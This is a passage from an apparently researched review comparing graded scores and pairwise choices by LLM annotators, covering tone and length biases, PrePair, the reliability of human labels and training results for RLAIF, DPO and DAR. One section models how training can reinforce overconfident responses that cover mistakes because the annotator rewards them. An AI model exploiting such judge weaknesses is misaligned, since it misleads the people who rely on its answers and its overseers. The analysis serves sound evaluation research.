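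But scores might look more stable only because small changes don't show up on a coarse scale. Suppose an annotator's underlying scores for two responses are 5.4 and 5.6, which round to 5 and 6. An assertive rewrite raises the first to 5.9, which puts it ahead, but both scores now round to 6, so the verdict becomes a tie and doesn't count as a change. With whole-number scores, the losing response has to gain at least two points to overtake its rival.

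The 9% figure may partly reflect this. Tripathi and colleagues say they average the seven possible scores, weighted by probability, which should almost never give two different texts the same score. Yet they report identical scores for 85% to 93% of the matched pairs in the IFEval data, compared with ties in 2% to 7% of choices. They probably rounded the averages or used the single most probable score instead, at least for this count.

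Coarse scores hide real differences. In Landesberg's study, when two responses received the same score, choosing between them directly gave the right answer for most pairs. Good responses can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the two responses to each question averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for scores to show improvement.

Rounding can turn a wrong order into a tie, but never into the right order. This helps to separate the explanations, because if scores put the better response ahead on pairs where pairwise choices fail, a coarse scale can't be the reason.

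Tripathi and colleagues had the two largest annotators judge, by pairwise choice and by score, a response that followed all three formatting rules against one that broke one, two or three of them. Both methods usually identified the better response, especially when the other broke more rules. When the worse response was rewritten to sound assertive, choices became much less accurate if it broke one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. An assertive tone could therefore outweigh a broken rule in choices, but rarely in scores. However, a flaw in the rewrites may have helped the scores stay accurate. In one published example, a camera advertisement, the assertive version also drops the required word "innovative", which makes it easier to mark down.

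Jeong and colleagues provide a cleaner test with LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't. The annotators scored each response on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probability, so ties should be rare. They used the same kind of averaged score on 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench. The table shows agreement with the human labels.

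| Annotator | Adversarial: scores | Adversarial: choices | Ordinary: scores | Ordinary: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.35% | 36.05% | 75.70% | 87.99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.05% | 68.03% | 91.90% | 96.09% |
| GPT-4 | 82.76% | 77.74% | 88.55% | 95.81% |
| GPT-4o | 87.77% | 85.89% | 90.22% | 93.85% |

Graded scores did better than pairwise choices on every row of the adversarial set and worse on every row of the ordinary set. Every adversarial percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 319 pairs, so dropped ties can't explain the lead, though they might in He and colleagues' comparison. GPT-4's scores were right on 264 pairs and its choices on 248. This supports the salience explanation, since coarse scores alone would not produce more correct orderings.

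For weak annotators, scoring can have an advantage without being accurate. GPT-3.5's pairwise choices were well below chance because it preferred the polished but wrong response more often than not. Its scores were close to chance, so scoring mostly removed that bias, but GPT-3.5 still couldn't reliably pick the better response. For GPT-4o, a stronger annotator, scoring led by only six pairs, which could be due to chance.

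On the ordinary pairs, choices matched people's judgments more often than scores did, by 3.6 to 12.3 percentage points even when the scores were averaged. Direct comparison seems to make all differences more noticeable, including the ones that matter. On MT-Bench, choices also did better for the four GPT models, but scores did better by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Both results differ from those of He and colleagues, whose annotators agreed with people more often when they scored ordinary pairs than when they chose between the responses.

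### Judging each response before comparing them

If the other response distracts the annotator, the annotator should choose better after examining each response alone. Jeong and colleagues tested this with a method called PrePair. The annotator first writes a short assessment of each response in a separate prompt. It then receives both responses and both assessments and chooses the better response.

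One LLMBar instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The first response lists many applications, including self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. The second describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and people preferred it because the instruction asked for a single example. When GPT-3.5 compared the two responses together, it chose the first, praising its breadth. When it assessed them separately, it noted that the first went beyond the instruction and then chose the second.

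The researchers compared PrePair with two simpler methods. In one, the annotator reasons about both responses together before choosing. In the other, it writes a separate assessment of each response, as in PrePair, but with both in view. The table shows accuracy on the adversarial pairs.

| Annotator | Choice only | Joint reasoning | Separate assessments, both visible | PrePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
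| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.05% | 31.66% | 37.62% | 54.23% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.75% | 41.07% | 43.26% | 53.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.59% | 50.47% | 61.44% | 70.84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.03% | 63.01% | 68.65% | 78.06% |
| GPT-4 | 77.74% | 77.12% | 78.37% | 80.88% |
| GPT-4o | 85.89% | 83.07% | 86.21% | 86.21% |

PrePair raises accuracy by an average of 11.1 percentage points (the 24.48% improvement that Jeong and colleagues report is the average relative gain). Writing separate assessments with both responses visible raises accuracy by only 3.1 points, so most of PrePair's benefit comes from hiding the other response during each assessment. This is the most direct evidence that side-by-side presentation causes some of the errors.

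Reasoning about both responses together lowered accuracy for four of the six annotators. The annotators often noticed the flaw but gave it too little weight and chose the flawed response anyway. The researchers read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong choice, and 64 of them accurately described the flawed response's weaknesses.

Explicit criteria also helped. When Jeong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write its own criteria for each instruction before judging, its accuracy rose from 36.05% to 53.92%, almost as much as with PrePair. Using both methods raised it to 58.31%. A general warning in the prompt is much less reliable. Tripathi and colleagues told their annotators not to let length influence how they judged the formatting responses, but the annotators still tended to favour wordy ones when choosing between responses.

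PrePair needs three calls to the annotator instead of one, though a developer can reuse the assessment of a response in several comparisons. It may also be less accurate on ordinary pairs. On MT-Bench, it lowered agreement with people from 67.9% to 65.3% for GPT-4 and from 67.2% to 64.1% for GPT-4o-mini, and made little difference for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

### Newer annotators have different biases

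The difference between scores and choices was smallest for the strongest annotator in Jeong and colleagues' tests, so it might disappear with current models. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they still react to irrelevant changes. But all their tests used choices, so the results don't show whether scores would have been more stable.

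Length bias has changed direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred padded responses, while all five of the 2026 models penalized padding enough to reject a better answer that contained it. The direction also varied among earlier models. *Judging the Judges* reports that Gemini and Llama models preferred responses with added filler, GPT-4o was almost neutral and Claude preferred the shorter version. All of them correctly preferred a longer response when the shorter one was incomplete. A fixed correction for length would therefore help some annotators and make others worse.

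Emotional tone remains a problem. Across the padding and tone tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 77% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 97% to 84%. Some of this drop may reflect sound judgement, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the edits and may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional. The same rewrites tended to change the verdicts of nearly all the models, which would happen if the edits had made those answers worse.

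Choices can hide a bias too, because a verdict of A or B is coarser than any score. With four kinds of cue, including emotional tone and invented citations, the median typed decision model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points without changing its verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts. A developer who uses the probability as a reward would pass these shifts on to the policy.

Scoring responses separately doesn't remove bias either. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges for 12 biases and finds that strong judges remain highly susceptible to several. One of these judges is Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model, which gives each response its own score.

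Some score biases don't affect agreement. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports large shifts in scores between languages, while accuracy on pairs stayed fairly stable. Llama 3's accuracy on pairs of chat responses was 87.6% in English, 85.6% in Russian and 85.4% in Italian, counting ties as correct. If an annotator adds a point to everything written in Italian, both responses to an Italian prompt gain equally and their order doesn't change. The shift also cancels out in He and colleagues' training method, which subtracts the average score for each prompt. The shift would matter to a developer who kept only responses above a fixed score.

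### Why ordinary pairs miss exploitable flaws

In Jeong and colleagues' results, the form with higher agreement on ordinary pairs does worse on adversarial ones. A developer who tested GPT-3.5 only on ordinary pairs would pick pairwise choices over graded scores, because their agreement is higher (88% against 76%), but that annotator prefers the wrong response in almost two-thirds of adversarial cases.

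Adding a few adversarial pairs to the test would hardly change this. Let $g_o$ be the lead of choices on ordinary pairs and $g_a$ the lead of scores on adversarial ones. Scores have higher agreement overall only if the share of adversarial pairs exceeds

$$\frac{g_o}{g_o + g_a}$$

For GPT-3.5 this is 12.29 / (12.29 + 16.30), or 43%. It is about 30% for GPT-4o-mini, 59% for GPT-4 and 66% for GPT-4o. A dataset of typical responses probably contains fewer pairs designed to mislead an annotator.

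Training can change the mix, because it makes whatever the annotator rewards more common. Suppose 2% of a policy's responses cover a mistake with unwarranted confidence, and the annotator prefers such a response to a sound one 70% of the time. If the policy writes responses in random pairs, only about 4% of the pairs contain one of each kind, so this weakness lowers agreement by less than 3 percentage points. Now suppose that each round of training makes the policy imitate the winners of these pairs. If *p* is the share of overconfident responses, the next round's share is

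$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p) \times 0.7$$

The share grows from 2% to 10% after five rounds and to 41% after ten. Real training algorithms don't copy winners this simply, but they also reinforce small advantages repeatedly. This can happen without any planning by the policy, as long as it occasionally produces an overconfident response for the annotator to reward.

Tripathi and colleagues showed that someone could easily exploit such a preference. They ranked the six models in MT-Bench by Elo, a rating system based on wins and losses, and made the tone of the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive. Those models rose sharply in the ranking when Llama-3.3-70B chose between responses. The ranking changed less when the researchers instead derived the wins and losses from Llama's scores.

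That result covers one tone, which the researchers chose in advance. If the annotator ignored assertiveness, training a policy on its scores would not reinforce an assertive tone, but it would still reinforce any other feature that raised the scores without improving the response.

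## How reliable the human labels are as a standard

In LLMBar, one response in each pair follows the instruction and the other doesn't, so Jeong and colleagues could tell when an annotator was wrong. Ordinary preference datasets don't allow this check. For the summaries and dialogues that He and colleagues used, the response a person chose counts as the right answer. But that person might have ranked the responses differently when scoring them, another person might have chosen the other response, and either of them might have missed a factual mistake.

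### Scores and choices from the same people

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues, half from the helpfulness set and half from the harmlessness set. Each student rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same responses in pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Two students judged each pair in both forms.

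The table shows how often two verdicts on the same pair of responses matched. For ratings, the higher-rated response counts as the choice, and equal ratings count as a tie. The last two columns are calculated from the published agreement rates. The final column gives half credit when exactly one of the two verdicts is a tie.

| Verdicts compared | Same | Opposite | Agreement with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
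| Two students, both rating | 54% | 14% | 70% |
| Two students, both choosing | 59% | 19% | 70% |
| One student, rating and choosing | 60% | 12% | 74% |

Students agreed with each other equally often when rating and when choosing, once ties received half credit. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for the common assumption that choices give better data than ratings. Switching between rating and choosing changed a student's verdict almost as often as two students disagreed with each other.

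They conclude that ratings and choices may measure different things, partly because agreement across the two forms was weaker than agreement within one form. But this was true only after they removed the pairs on which two students differed most, and removing those pairs raises agreement between students by design. On all 720 pairs, kappa was 0.50 for one student across the two forms, and only 0.38 to 0.40 for two students using the same form.

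The study also can't separate the effect of form from ordinary inconsistency, because students didn't repeat the same task. A student who rates a response 3 one week and 4 the next may reverse the implied choice between two responses without any change of form.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had reported a starker result. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices, with "equal" allowed, for responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The ratings and choices disagreed on 59.4% of 500 pairs that people judged and 58% of 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 Turbo judged.

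Most of these conflicts involve a tie in one form and a preference in the other. The two forms favoured opposite responses on only 14.2% of the pairs judged by people and 8.9% of those judged by GPT-3.5. With half credit for one-sided ties, people's ratings and choices agreed on about 63% of pairs, which is low given that chance alone would give about 56%. People agreed with each other about as often. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement under the same half-credit rule. They collected the ratings and choices independently, so disagreement between people could account for much of the conflict between forms.

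Bansal and colleagues suggest that people look for different qualities when they rate a response than when they choose between two, but their evidence on which qualities is mixed. In their summary, people rate dense responses higher but prefer accurate ones in direct comparisons. In one of their examples, however, raters penalised a dense response, while people comparing it with another response preferred it because they found the other one dull.

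Developers originally asked people to compare responses partly because scoring them seemed too hard. In early experiments at OpenAI, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for a number. Licht and colleagues also cite several studies in which comparisons ranked texts more reliably than direct ratings did. Those studies don't necessarily conflict with the students' results, because a ranking averages out errors over many comparisons of each text, and a typical preference dataset doesn't have that many.

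### Do human choices favour AI choices?

If people use different standards when they rate and when they choose, human labels collected as choices might favour an AI annotator that also chooses. Bansal and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 instructions. People then compared the picks with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

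Whether AI choices had a clear lead over AI ratings depended on how people evaluated the responses. When people evaluated by choosing, a random Alpaca response beat DaVinci-003 33.9% of the time, compared with 39.2% for responses picked using AI ratings and 45.1% for those picked using AI choices. When people evaluated by rating, AI ratings improved the win rate by 5 percentage points and AI choices by 4.3, a difference far too small to be meaningful with 553 instructions.

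The two reward models also had different training objectives, which could have affected the result. Bansal and colleagues checked this by converting the ratings into choices before training, and the pattern remained.

Other results suggest that using the same form for AI and human labels isn't always an advantage. Dsouza and Kovatchev obtained labels from eight small language models by measuring the perplexity of each response separately and treating the response with the lower perplexity as the preferred one. Perplexity is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. The method resembles scoring because it never shows a model both responses together, yet its labels correlated more strongly with the students' choices than with their ratings. Licht and colleagues' larger models also matched human choices about equally often whether they scored responses or chose between them.

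If human choices do favour AI choices, He and colleagues should have found higher human agreement with AI preference than with AI reward, but they found the opposite. Their treatment of order bias may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for each choice in both orders, recorded reversed verdicts as "equal" and left those pairs out of the reward model's training data, so they kept only the AI choices that were the same in both orders. He and colleagues gave reversed verdicts half credit, which lowered the agreement of annotators with a strong order bias. That loss, the missing tie rule or the confusing harmlessness prompt could easily have outweighed any advantage AI preference had from taking the same form as the human labels.

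On the other hand, if the human labels favour choices, the lead for scores would be more impressive because scores led despite a disadvantage. A direct test would collect both human ratings and human choices for the same pairs and compare AI scores and AI choices with each, but He and colleagues had only human choices.

### How often people agree with one another

Human agreement on these kinds of text is modest. The table gives the measured rates alongside the agreement expected by chance. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts instead of two, so chance agreement is lower in their study. The other two studies allowed ties, and their rates give half credit when only one of the two judgments is a tie.

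| Texts | Who judged | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries and positive story continuations | Two of the researchers | about 60% | 25% |
| Reddit summaries | A researcher and a hired labeller | 46% | 25% |
| Anthropic dialogues | Two students | 70% | about 52% |
| Alpaca responses | One person and the majority of three | 62.7% | about 55% |

Agreement of 60% on four options gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.47, equivalent to about 73% agreement on a balanced choice between two. This is close to the 73–77% that Lee and colleagues cited for a later set of Reddit summaries. The hired labellers' 46% is equivalent to only about 64%, even though Ziegler and colleagues had given them instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The researchers' idea of a good summary evidently didn't get across to the labellers well.

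The students' 70% agreement suggests that He and colleagues' best annotators had little room to improve on helpfulness, where scores reached 72% to 74%. The figure is less useful for harmlessness because Dsouza and Kovatchev asked the students to judge general "quality" and deliberately left the term undefined. One student may have marked down an unsafe answer and another an unhelpful refusal. People who all looked for harm would probably agree more often.

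Agreement also depends on how evenly people are split between the two responses. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A. Two people picked at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If only 60% prefer A, they will agree 52% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. An AI annotator that always picks the majority's favourite would match a random person's label 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

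Bansal and colleagues found that when ratings and choices conflicted, the paired responses were closer in perceived quality and people's choices between them varied more. Ziegler and colleagues warn that there is often no clear right answer when choosing between similar responses.

Human labels are least reliable when two responses are similar, which is also when whole-number scores tie most often, so much of the difference between AI reward and AI preference comes from these pairs. If people split 60 to 40 on the tied pairs, an annotator that always chose the majority's favourite would agree with 60% of the human labels on those pairs, only 10 percentage points more than one that gave tied scores and received half credit.

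But people don't always find the same pairs difficult when rating as when choosing. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured how far apart two students were on each pair in both tasks, and the correlation between the tasks was only 0.2. They also tried to settle disputed pairs by pooling ratings and choices, but this hardly changed overall agreement, and the disputed pairs still had no clear label.

### When more than one answer is defensible

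A majority label doesn't show why people disagreed. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose response A and 40 choose response B. The 60 may think only A is acceptable, and the 40 only B. Or all 100 may find both responses acceptable and have picked one arbitrarily because they had to choose. The label is the same either way, but an AI annotator that scores the responses equally has missed a real dispute in the first case and given a sensible answer in the second.

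Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such tasks indeterminate. They say a person's answer depends on which answers the person considers reasonable, any lapse of attention, and how the person picks one when several seem reasonable. They prove that even without lapses of attention, forced choices aren't enough to determine which answers people considered reasonable. The task needs an extra option, such as "maybe" or "either", for people who would accept more than one answer.

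Their alternative is to collect response sets. For a pair of responses, it would work like this:

1. Each person marks every verdict they consider reasonable: A, B or both.
2. The researcher calculates the share of people who accept each verdict. If 60 people accept only A, 10 accept only B and 30 accept both, the shares are 90% for A and 40% for B.
3. The AI annotator answers the same question several times, which gives its own shares, for instance 80% and 50%.
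4. The researcher averages the squared differences between the two sets of shares. Here both differences are 0.1, so the error is 0.01.
5. The researcher checks whether the annotator with the lowest error also makes the best decisions in use, such as which responses to filter out.

Forced choices are most misleading when people and AI annotators resolve doubtful cases differently. If people who can't decide tend to pick the longer response, an AI annotator with the same habit will agree with them more often on pairs where either choice would have been fine, while one with the opposite habit will agree less often, even though its judgement is no worse.

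Guerdan and colleagues tested five models as judges of toxic online comments. The dataset combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option, so they had to assume what share of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the judge that agreed most with the majority label was the best of the five. At 40%, the judge selected this way matched people's filtering decisions only 42% of the time, while another judge matched all of them.

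The response-set measure had the opposite weakness. The judge it selected matched 96% of the decisions at 40%, but only 6% at zero, where the best judge matched 61%. Neither measure was reliable across all the assumptions, so collecting actual response sets is safer than guessing them from forced choices.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that, in the worst case, judges selected with forced choices performed 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

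In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the selection of judges more than changing the agreement measure did. When raters also had a "maybe"-type option, one rating per item worked as well as three forced-choice ratings. Random human errors had a surprisingly small effect on which judge scored best, which fits the earlier calculation for independent label errors.

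For AI reward, an "either is fine" option in preference datasets would show which tied scores were sensible and which had missed a difference.

### Testing an AI annotator against a panel

Even a good measure of agreement doesn't settle how high it must be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that asks whether an AI annotator represents a group of people as well as one of its own members does. For choices between responses, the steps are as follows:

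1. At least three people and the AI annotator judge the same 50 to 100 pairs.
2. The researcher sets one person aside, say Anna. For each pair, the researcher calculates the share of the remaining people who agree with the AI and the share who agree with Anna.
3. The AI wins the pair if its share is at least as high as Anna's. Anna wins if hers is at least as high as the AI's. If the shares are equal, both win.
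4. The researcher compares the two win rates, allowing the AI to be slightly worse because it is much cheaper. A paired t-test checks whether the AI's win rate is above Anna's minus this allowance, called ε.
5. The researcher repeats the process for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The AI passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

Suppose the AI is closer to the others on 20 of 100 pairs, Anna is closer on 25, and they are equally close on 55. The AI's win rate is 75% and Anna's is 80%. If ε is 0.15, the p-value is about 0.07 and the AI fails against Anna. If ε is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.014, and the AI would pass even after the correction if the results for two other people were similar. The verdict therefore depends on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to give up for lower cost, and passing doesn't mean the AI is better than a person.

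Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six language models and four prompting techniques. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. This shows that a model can often replace a human annotator, but trying many combinations of model and prompt raises the chance that one passes by luck. Including examples in the prompt generally helped, while asking for reasoning or combining several judgements did not bring similar benefits.

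The test was designed for small groups who all judge the same items, but large preference datasets divide the items among many people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the requirement that everyone judge the same items. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a few human labels for each, then replaces one of the human labels with the AI's. The AI passes if agreement in the mixed panel is not meaningfully lower than in the all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough. Language models passed in about half of the real-data setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

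Both tests need several human labels per item. If a dataset has only one, a researcher comparing AI reward with AI preference would have to collect extra labels for perhaps 100 pairs, which is affordable. Calderon and colleagues also define an average advantage probability, which is the probability that the AI's verdict is at least as close to the panel's as a randomly chosen member's is. This measure suits the comparison better than a pass or fail result. The researcher could calculate it for both scores and choices, but would again need a fair rule for tied scores.

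An annotator can also score low on agreement because it is right. If most of the panel overlooks a false claim, an AI that notices it will agree with the panel less often than the person it is meant to replace.

### Labels that people get wrong

A human annotator who doesn't know who the South African president is has to judge the Zuma and Ramaphosa answers by how they read. They might prefer the more careful Ramaphosa answer, or they might take its advice to check a recent source as a sign of doubt and choose Zuma. Choosing Zuma would be a sincere mistake, but it would still lower the agreement score of an AI annotator that chose Ramaphosa.

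Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models on 60,000 human comparisons, and the models learned mainly to copy whole sentences from the source. People preferred these summaries even to ones written by humans, although not to a simple baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source. The researchers suspect that the models learned to copy because some labellers took a shortcut and checked for copied text to judge whether a summary was accurate.

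The labellers were only partly at fault. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to stay accurate. They could have followed the instructions perfectly and still rewarded something the researchers didn't want. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it, since this shows only that the model has learned what those people reward. Human-AI agreement has the same limitation.

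A bias toward a superficial feature, such as length, may be found in one set of human labels but be absent from another, because instructions, annotators and responses vary. Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in length between the responses their human annotators preferred and those they rejected.

Human labels are a more reliable standard when the task has a marking scheme. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten answers to 14 problems from high-school mathematics exams. Experts marked each answer step by step against a rubric. When a second grader marked 50 of the answers without seeing the original marks, 41 received the same mark and none differed by two points or more. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, by contrast, two students rating the same responses on a five-point scale agreed exactly only 36% of the time. People can score very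 consistently when they share precise criteria and know the subject.

Four AI judges given the same rubric and a reference solution did much worse. The table shows their results on the students' answers and on 224 language-model solutions to the same problems.

| Judge | Students: exact mark | Students: off by 2+ points | AI-written: exact mark | AI-written: off by 2+ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
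| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

The results for AI-written solutions matter more for training, because a policy's responses are also AI-written. They are better but still far from the human grader's consistency. Most of Gemini's 64 large errors on the students' answers came from leniency. In 26 cases, it misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit for missing reasoning. In another 20, it overlooked logical gaps that the experts had penalised.

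Exact marks are a harsh test for AI reward, because a judge can get every mark wrong and still rank the answers correctly. *RealMath-Eval* tests only scores, so it can't show whether pairwise choices would be more accurate. Its data would allow that comparison, because 16 answers to each of 14 problems form 1,680 pairs, and the experts' marks show which answer is better in every untied pair.

AI judges were harder to mislead when they scored responses than when they chose between them in the experiments with planted flaws and adversarial pairs, which give the best evidence on how the two methods compare against a known answer. On ordinary chat pairs, though, Jeong and colleagues' GPT annotators agreed with people more often when they chose than when they scored.

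Some of that agreement may come from a pleasant style that sways both people and AI annotators. Measuring how much would require independently checking the correctness of ordinary responses, rather than ones written to mislead.

### When people's preferences are the goal

For many requests, a label can only be checked against what people think. If 90 of 100 users prefer one birthday poem to another, an AI annotator that prefers the other is wrong about what users want, even if it can defend its choice well. A developer who wants to serve those users has good reason to train on their preferences, and disagreement with experts or another AI would not show that the users were mistaken.

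This defence works only for labels from the right people. Ziegler and colleagues' hired labellers often disagreed with the researchers, and a group of computer science students may want different things from a chatbot than its other users do. The defence is also weaker for responses that make factual claims. Someone who prefers a confident false answer usually wants a true one and would change their mind on learning of the mistake, so the label doesn't reflect what they want.

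Developers can reduce random mistakes by collecting several labels for each pair. If each person is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three people is right 94% of the time. A 10-point difference in accuracy between scores and choices would appear as an 8.8-point difference in agreement with the majority label, compared with 7 points for a single label. The improvement is smaller on close pairs. When 60% of people prefer a response, the majority of three picks it only 65% of the time.

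On a fixed budget, labelling more pairs is sometimes better than labelling the same pairs repeatedly. Under the same assumptions, a researcher who can afford 3,000 labels would detect a difference between scores and choices more easily by labelling 3,000 pairs once than by labelling 1,000 pairs three times, because the difference would be about 1.4 times as large relative to its standard error. Some pairs still need repeated labels, because without them the researcher can't measure how much people disagree or test whether an AI annotator could replace one of them.

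More labels don't remove mistakes that people share. If most people find a false answer more convincing, a larger panel will only make the wrong label more certain. Adding AI annotators may not help either. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's perplexity test, the language models agreed with each other far more than with people. Kappa was at least 0.75 for every pair of models compared, so several such models would add little independent evidence.

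Experts can correct some shared mistakes, as the consistent marking in *RealMath-Eval* suggests, but they may not share users' tastes. A dataset can therefore use experts or automatic checks to label which response is factually correct or follows the instruction, and users to label which of two acceptable responses they prefer. A comparison of AI reward and AI preference could then report accuracy on the checked pairs separately from agreement on matters of taste. A single agreement rate would hide cases where one method does better on the checked pairs but worse on taste.

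## Training experiments: whether better agreement gives better models

Developers train on AI judgements to get a better policy, and agreement with human labels is only a predictor of whether they will get one. To test how well it predicts this, researchers have to train one policy on scores and another on choices, then compare the results. The two experiments closest to this test each also changed something besides the form of the judgement.

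### Direct scores against a reward model

Lee and colleagues ran the better controlled of the two experiments, on Reddit summaries. They trained two policies from the same small PaLM 2 model, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same small AI annotator. The first policy learned from pairwise AI preference. The annotator chose between pairs of summaries, and a reward model trained on those choices scored the policy's new summaries. The second policy used direct-RLAIF, in which the annotator scores each new summary directly.

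People then ranked summaries from the different models without knowing which model had written each one. Longer summaries tend to win such comparisons, so Lee and colleagues also estimated what the win rates would have been if the summaries were equally long.

| Comparison | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| AI preference against the starting model | 68% | 59% |
| AI reward against the starting model | 74% | 65% |
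| AI reward against AI preference | 60% | 56% |

This is the best training evidence for AI reward, because people judged the outcome. But only the preference-trained policy learned through a reward model instead of directly from the annotator. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why it did worse, since the reward model copies the annotator imperfectly and becomes less accurate as the policy changes. If so, a policy that learned directly from the annotator's choices during training might have done as well as the reward-trained one.

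The reward model doesn't seem to have been a poor copy of the annotator, at least at the start. It matched human labels on 66.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 62.7% for the annotator, even though the annotator was tested only on pairs with confident human labels. A reward model learns from many choices, so it can average out some of the annotator's random mistakes. Staleness is therefore a more likely problem than poor copying, although the test sets differ.

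Direct scores also worked for helpful dialogue, with the starting model itself as the annotator. People preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 66% of the time, compared with 63% for a policy trained on the choices of a much larger annotator.

### Choices and scores on new responses

Guo and colleagues removed the reward model from preference training in 2024, with a method called online AI feedback. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes how it works. At each step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, the annotator picks one, and training changes the policy straight away. The usual loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO):

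$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, π is the policy's probability of writing a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's. The function σ, from the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference into a probability. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the starting model. Two variants, IPO and SLiC, replace the logarithm of σ with other functions.

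In their 2025 study, He and colleagues compared these three methods with four that learn from scores. They used Qwen2-7B as the policy and Qwen2-72B as the annotator. Two of the four, PPO and RLOO, are established reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO trains an additional model to predict rewards, while RLOO compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. In the third method, the policy writes four responses and learns to imitate the one with the highest score. The fourth is their own method, Direct Advantage Regression (DAR). The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred each trained policy to the starting model.

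| Method | Trained on | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed dataset | Human choices | 67.17% | 81.34% | 77.91% |
| DPO | AI preference | 78.47% | 89.77% | 83.55% |
| IPO | AI preference | 76.33% | 79.74% | 84.89% |
| SLiC | AI preference | 78.29% | 90.86% | 83.99% |
| PPO | AI reward | 65.87% | 72.86% | 82.19% |
| RLOO | AI reward | 80.23% | 88.33% | 84.59% |
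| Imitating the best of four | AI reward | 98.07% | 88.26% | 84.37% |
| DAR | AI reward | 98.27% | 92.67% | 85.84% |

DAR has the highest win rate on all three tasks. But PPO, which also used the same annotator's scores, did worse than all three AI preference methods on every task. The best-performing established methods, RLOO for scores and SLiC for preferences, both average 84.4% across the tasks. If scores were simply better training data, all the methods that use them should have benefited.

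### How much the algorithm explains

DAR works as follows:

1. The policy writes four responses to a prompt, and the annotator scores each one.
2. The average of the four scores is subtracted from each, and the results are divided by their standard deviation across the batch. Call the result *A*.
3. Each response gets a weight of $e^{A/0.05}$. A second factor lowers the weight of responses that have become much more probable than they were in the starting model. No weight can exceed 20.
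4. The policy learns to imitate every response in proportion to its weight.

With these settings, DAR uses very little of the information in the margins between scores. Suppose four responses get 8, 7, 7 and 6, and the standard deviation for the batch is 1. Ignoring the second factor, the weights are 20, 1, 1 and almost 0. Scores of 10, 7, 7 and 4 would give the same weights, because any response more than 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap. DAR therefore mostly sorts responses into those to imitate and those to ignore. He and colleagues gave the margins as their main reason for preferring scores, but the margins can't explain much of DAR's success.

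Imitating the best of four responses uses even less information, because it requires only the top response to be identified. It still won 98% of comparisons on summaries, almost the same as DAR and about 18 points more than RLOO. An annotator could find the best of four with three pairwise choices, as in a knockout tournament. Training on those winners would have shown whether the gain came from imitation or scoring, but He and colleagues didn't try it. Their 2026 paper leaves best-of-four imitation out of this comparison.

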